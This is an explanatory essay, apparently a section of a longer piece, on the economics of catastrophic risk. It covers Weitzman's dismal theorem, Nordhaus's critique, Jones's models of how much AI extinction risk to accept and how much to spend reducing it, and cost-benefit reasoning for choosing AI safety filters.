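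The theorem therefore holds only if the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, extreme outcomes do not become rare too quickly, and no limit on the damage is known in advance. Weitzman thought climate change might meet these conditions. Using 22 studies and allowing for gases released by thawing soils, he estimated the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at about 5% and above 20°C at about 1%, though he called these figures extremely crude.

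### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, a pioneer of climate economics, disputed the conditions in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010). He describes an asteroid that a society could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, the society should pay even when the chance of a collision is 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus considers this unrealistic and suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

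Nordhaus also looked for fat tails in economic history, using data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output per person fell by at least 15% from peak to trough in 11% of the ten-year periods, and by more than half in about 1%. The exponent he used to describe how quickly larger declines became rarer was between 2.3 and 4.5, depending on the sample. With an exponent of 3, he calculates, the dismal theorem would apply only if η were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. With the lowest exponent, η would still have to be at least about 3.3.

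This is reasonable evidence about national economic disasters but weaker evidence about global ones. A collapsing country can trade with other countries, borrow from them or receive aid, but the world as a whole has no outside source of help. Records of past disasters also can't include human extinction, and Taleb and colleagues point out that evidence of ruin comes too late to be useful.

Another objection is that the theorem doesn't include any policies. Nordhaus notes that if nothing can stop the largest asteroids, they shouldn't affect how much anyone spends on deflection. Similarly, an AI filter that blocks help with biological weapons reduces the risk from one route to catastrophe, so its owner can't justify it by citing the total risk of extinction from AI.

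Weitzman had already answered an earlier version of this criticism. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, agrees that nobody would pay an infinite amount and that a limit on the loss removes the infinity. But the answer then depends heavily on the limit. His original paper sets it with a number λ (lambda), which measures how much consumption a society would give up to lower its chance of destruction. With λ = 100, roughly the value for an individual life, people would give up about 1% of a year's consumption to avoid a 0.01% chance of death. With η = 2, his equations imply that

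share of a year's consumption worth paying = *q*λ / (1 + *q*λ),

where *q* is the probability of destruction that the payment would remove. The table applies this to a 0.5% chance, Weitzman's own example, and to the yearly chance of about 1 in 100 million that Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years* gives for an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs. The dollar figures assume total American consumption of about $19 trillion a year.

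| λ | To remove a 0.5% chance | To remove the yearly asteroid risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% of consumption | $19 million |
| 1,000 | 83% | $190 million |
| 10,000 | 98% | $1.9 billion |

Nordhaus is right about the asteroid, because a finite limit means nobody has to spend everything on a tiny risk. But the limit still matters, as Weitzman argues, because the amount worth spending on asteroids varies a hundredfold with it. For the 0.5% risk, even the lowest value of λ justifies giving up a third of consumption, so uncertainty about λ is a poor reason to do little about a risk that probable.

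According to the *Chicago Policy Review*, the US government was then spending about $4 million a year on tracking asteroids. Nordhaus treats such choices as evidence that societies tolerate tiny risks of catastrophe, but they could equally be evidence of neglect.

Nordhaus and Weitzman also disagree about whether people can correct mistakes later. Nordhaus expects new knowledge to arrive in time, but that knowledge helps only if people can still reverse the mistake. Weitzman replies that about 35% of the carbon dioxide added to the air remains after a century, and 20% after a thousand years.

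People who worry about extreme outcomes don't always agree on which activities are likely to cause them, so a principle for extreme risks doesn't settle which activities it covers. Taleb and colleagues want severe limits on genetically modified crops because the crops could cause global harm. Weitzman considers the crops much less dangerous than climate change, since countless natural mutations have already occurred without producing a global disaster.

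### Jones's models of AI

The economist Charles Jones applied the same tools to AI. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In the first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a rate *g* and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Another year is worthwhile as long as

*g* > δ × *v*,

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, *v* is about 6, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000.

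Jones sets *g* at 10% and, for illustration, δ at 1%. At first, another year's use brings a gain of 10% and an expected loss of 6%. But life becomes more valuable as people get richer, so they should stop when *v* reaches 10. With η = 1, *v* rises so slowly that this takes 40 years. Consumption is then 55 times as high, and the accumulated risk of extinction is about one in three. With η = 2, people should stop after 4.5 years, at a risk of 4%, and with η = 3 after 2.4 years, at a risk of 2%. If δ is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss is 12% from the start and they should never use the AI.

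These results depend on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. If η is above 1, utility has a ceiling that even infinite consumption can't exceed. People who are already comfortable then have little to gain from becoming much richer, and a great deal to lose. Poor people have more to gain, so Jones expects them to be more willing to gamble.

The second model has a single decision with a single risk. The table shows the highest probability of extinction worth accepting, depending on whether AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%.

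| η | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

For η = 2 or 3, even infinite consumption does little to justify the gamble. Longer lives make it worthwhile at a 10% risk of extinction, which would otherwise have been reckless. This is because extra years of life don't lose their value as extra consumption does, and Jones measures them in the same units as the lives that extinction would end.

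Most of the increase comes from the lower death rate, as a short calculation shows. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, after allowing for births. With a death rate of 1%, the total is 2% a year, which makes the future worth 1/0.02 = 50 discounted years of life. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015 = 66.7. A gamble that offers 66.7 years instead of 50 is worthwhile if the chance of losing everything is below 25%, even if nobody gets any richer.

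In Jones's model, greater concern for the future makes people more cautious only if AI doesn't lengthen lives. With infinite consumption and η = 2, lowering the discount rate to −0.45% reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same. If AI lengthens lives, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because later generations would live longer too.

The 25% figure relies on two choices that favour the gamble:

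- Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, and acknowledges that many people would disagree. If extinction is ten times as bad as the loss of those discounted years, the acceptable risk falls from 25% to 2.5%.
- The model compares using AI now with never using it. Suppose the risk is 10% today and would be 2% after ten years of safety research. Leaving out gains in consumption, never using AI is worth 50 discounted years, using it now is worth 60, and waiting is worth about 62.6. Using AI immediately beats giving it up forever, but waiting beats both.

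Jones says that delay may be the best choice when it can lower the risk. A large acceptable risk in this model is therefore not an argument against safeguards or a temporary delay.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much to spend on making it safer. Jones starts from the usual American value of $10 million per life. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person. Spread over 20 years, this comes to about 6% of output per person each year. This is an upper limit, because the spending may remove only part of the risk.

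In Jones's main example, the risk of extinction over ten years is 1%. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending one full year of national output would remove a quarter of it. Jones calculates that the best choice is to spend 15.8% of output every year, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. In 10 million simulations with other assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of output. It was zero in 33% of them, typically because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. These calculations give no weight to future generations.

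However, the 15.8% is inconsistent with the paper's own value of life. Average consumption is about $56,000 a year, so giving up 15.8% of it for ten years costs about $88,000 per person. At $10 million per life, lowering the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points is worth only $33,000. The March 2025 draft uses ten years of spending to calculate how far the risk falls, but counts only about one year of lost consumption as the cost. If all ten years are counted, the main example justifies no spending. The simulation average is too high for the same reason.

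The case for large spending then depends on a higher risk. With a 5% risk and the other assumptions unchanged, the corrected calculation justifies spending about 8% of output a year. A 5% risk isn't far-fetched, since the median estimate of existential risk from AI in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on catastrophic risks, without relying on the interests of distant generations.

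### Choosing a safeguard when ruin is possible

A developer that gives preventing extinction absolute priority still benefits from measuring its safeguards' drawbacks. If two filters lower the probability of extinction equally, but one interrupts 5% of sessions and the other 0.75%, the developer has no reason to choose the first. Two safeguards rarely protect exactly equally, but developers often can't tell from tests which one protects better, as with Anthropic's older and newer Constitutional Classifiers.

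Even a developer that gives absolute priority to preventing extinction has reason to consider price before choosing the most restrictive safeguard. If the slightly more protective of two safeguards costs $20 million a year more, the developer could instead spend that money on security or monitoring, which might reduce the risk further. An expensive safeguard can also increase the risk if it drives users to a competitor with weaker protection.

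A developer that weighs costs against benefits has a different problem, because it must take a view of the most extreme outcomes. Nordhaus describes a useful test of how much those outcomes matter, using the example of building rules near an earthquake fault. Planners first work out the best rule for earthquakes that happen about once a century, then include rarer and rarer ones. The extremes matter little if the best rule soon stops changing, but planners can't safely ignore them if it keeps changing.

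The same test works for a filter. Suppose it costs $35 million a year and lowers the yearly probability of a $1 billion disaster by one percentage point, which prevents $10 million of expected damage. Suppose also that the reduction in probability is a tenth as big for each tenfold increase in disaster size, so that each size adds another $10 million. If the developer stops counting at $100 billion, the total is $30 million and the filter isn't worthwhile. Including $1 trillion disasters raises the total to $40 million, which makes the filter worthwhile. But if the reduction shrinks twentyfold at each step, the total never exceeds $20 million, no matter how large the disasters included. Two people who agree on the filter's price and its effect on $1 billion disasters could therefore still disagree about whether to install it.
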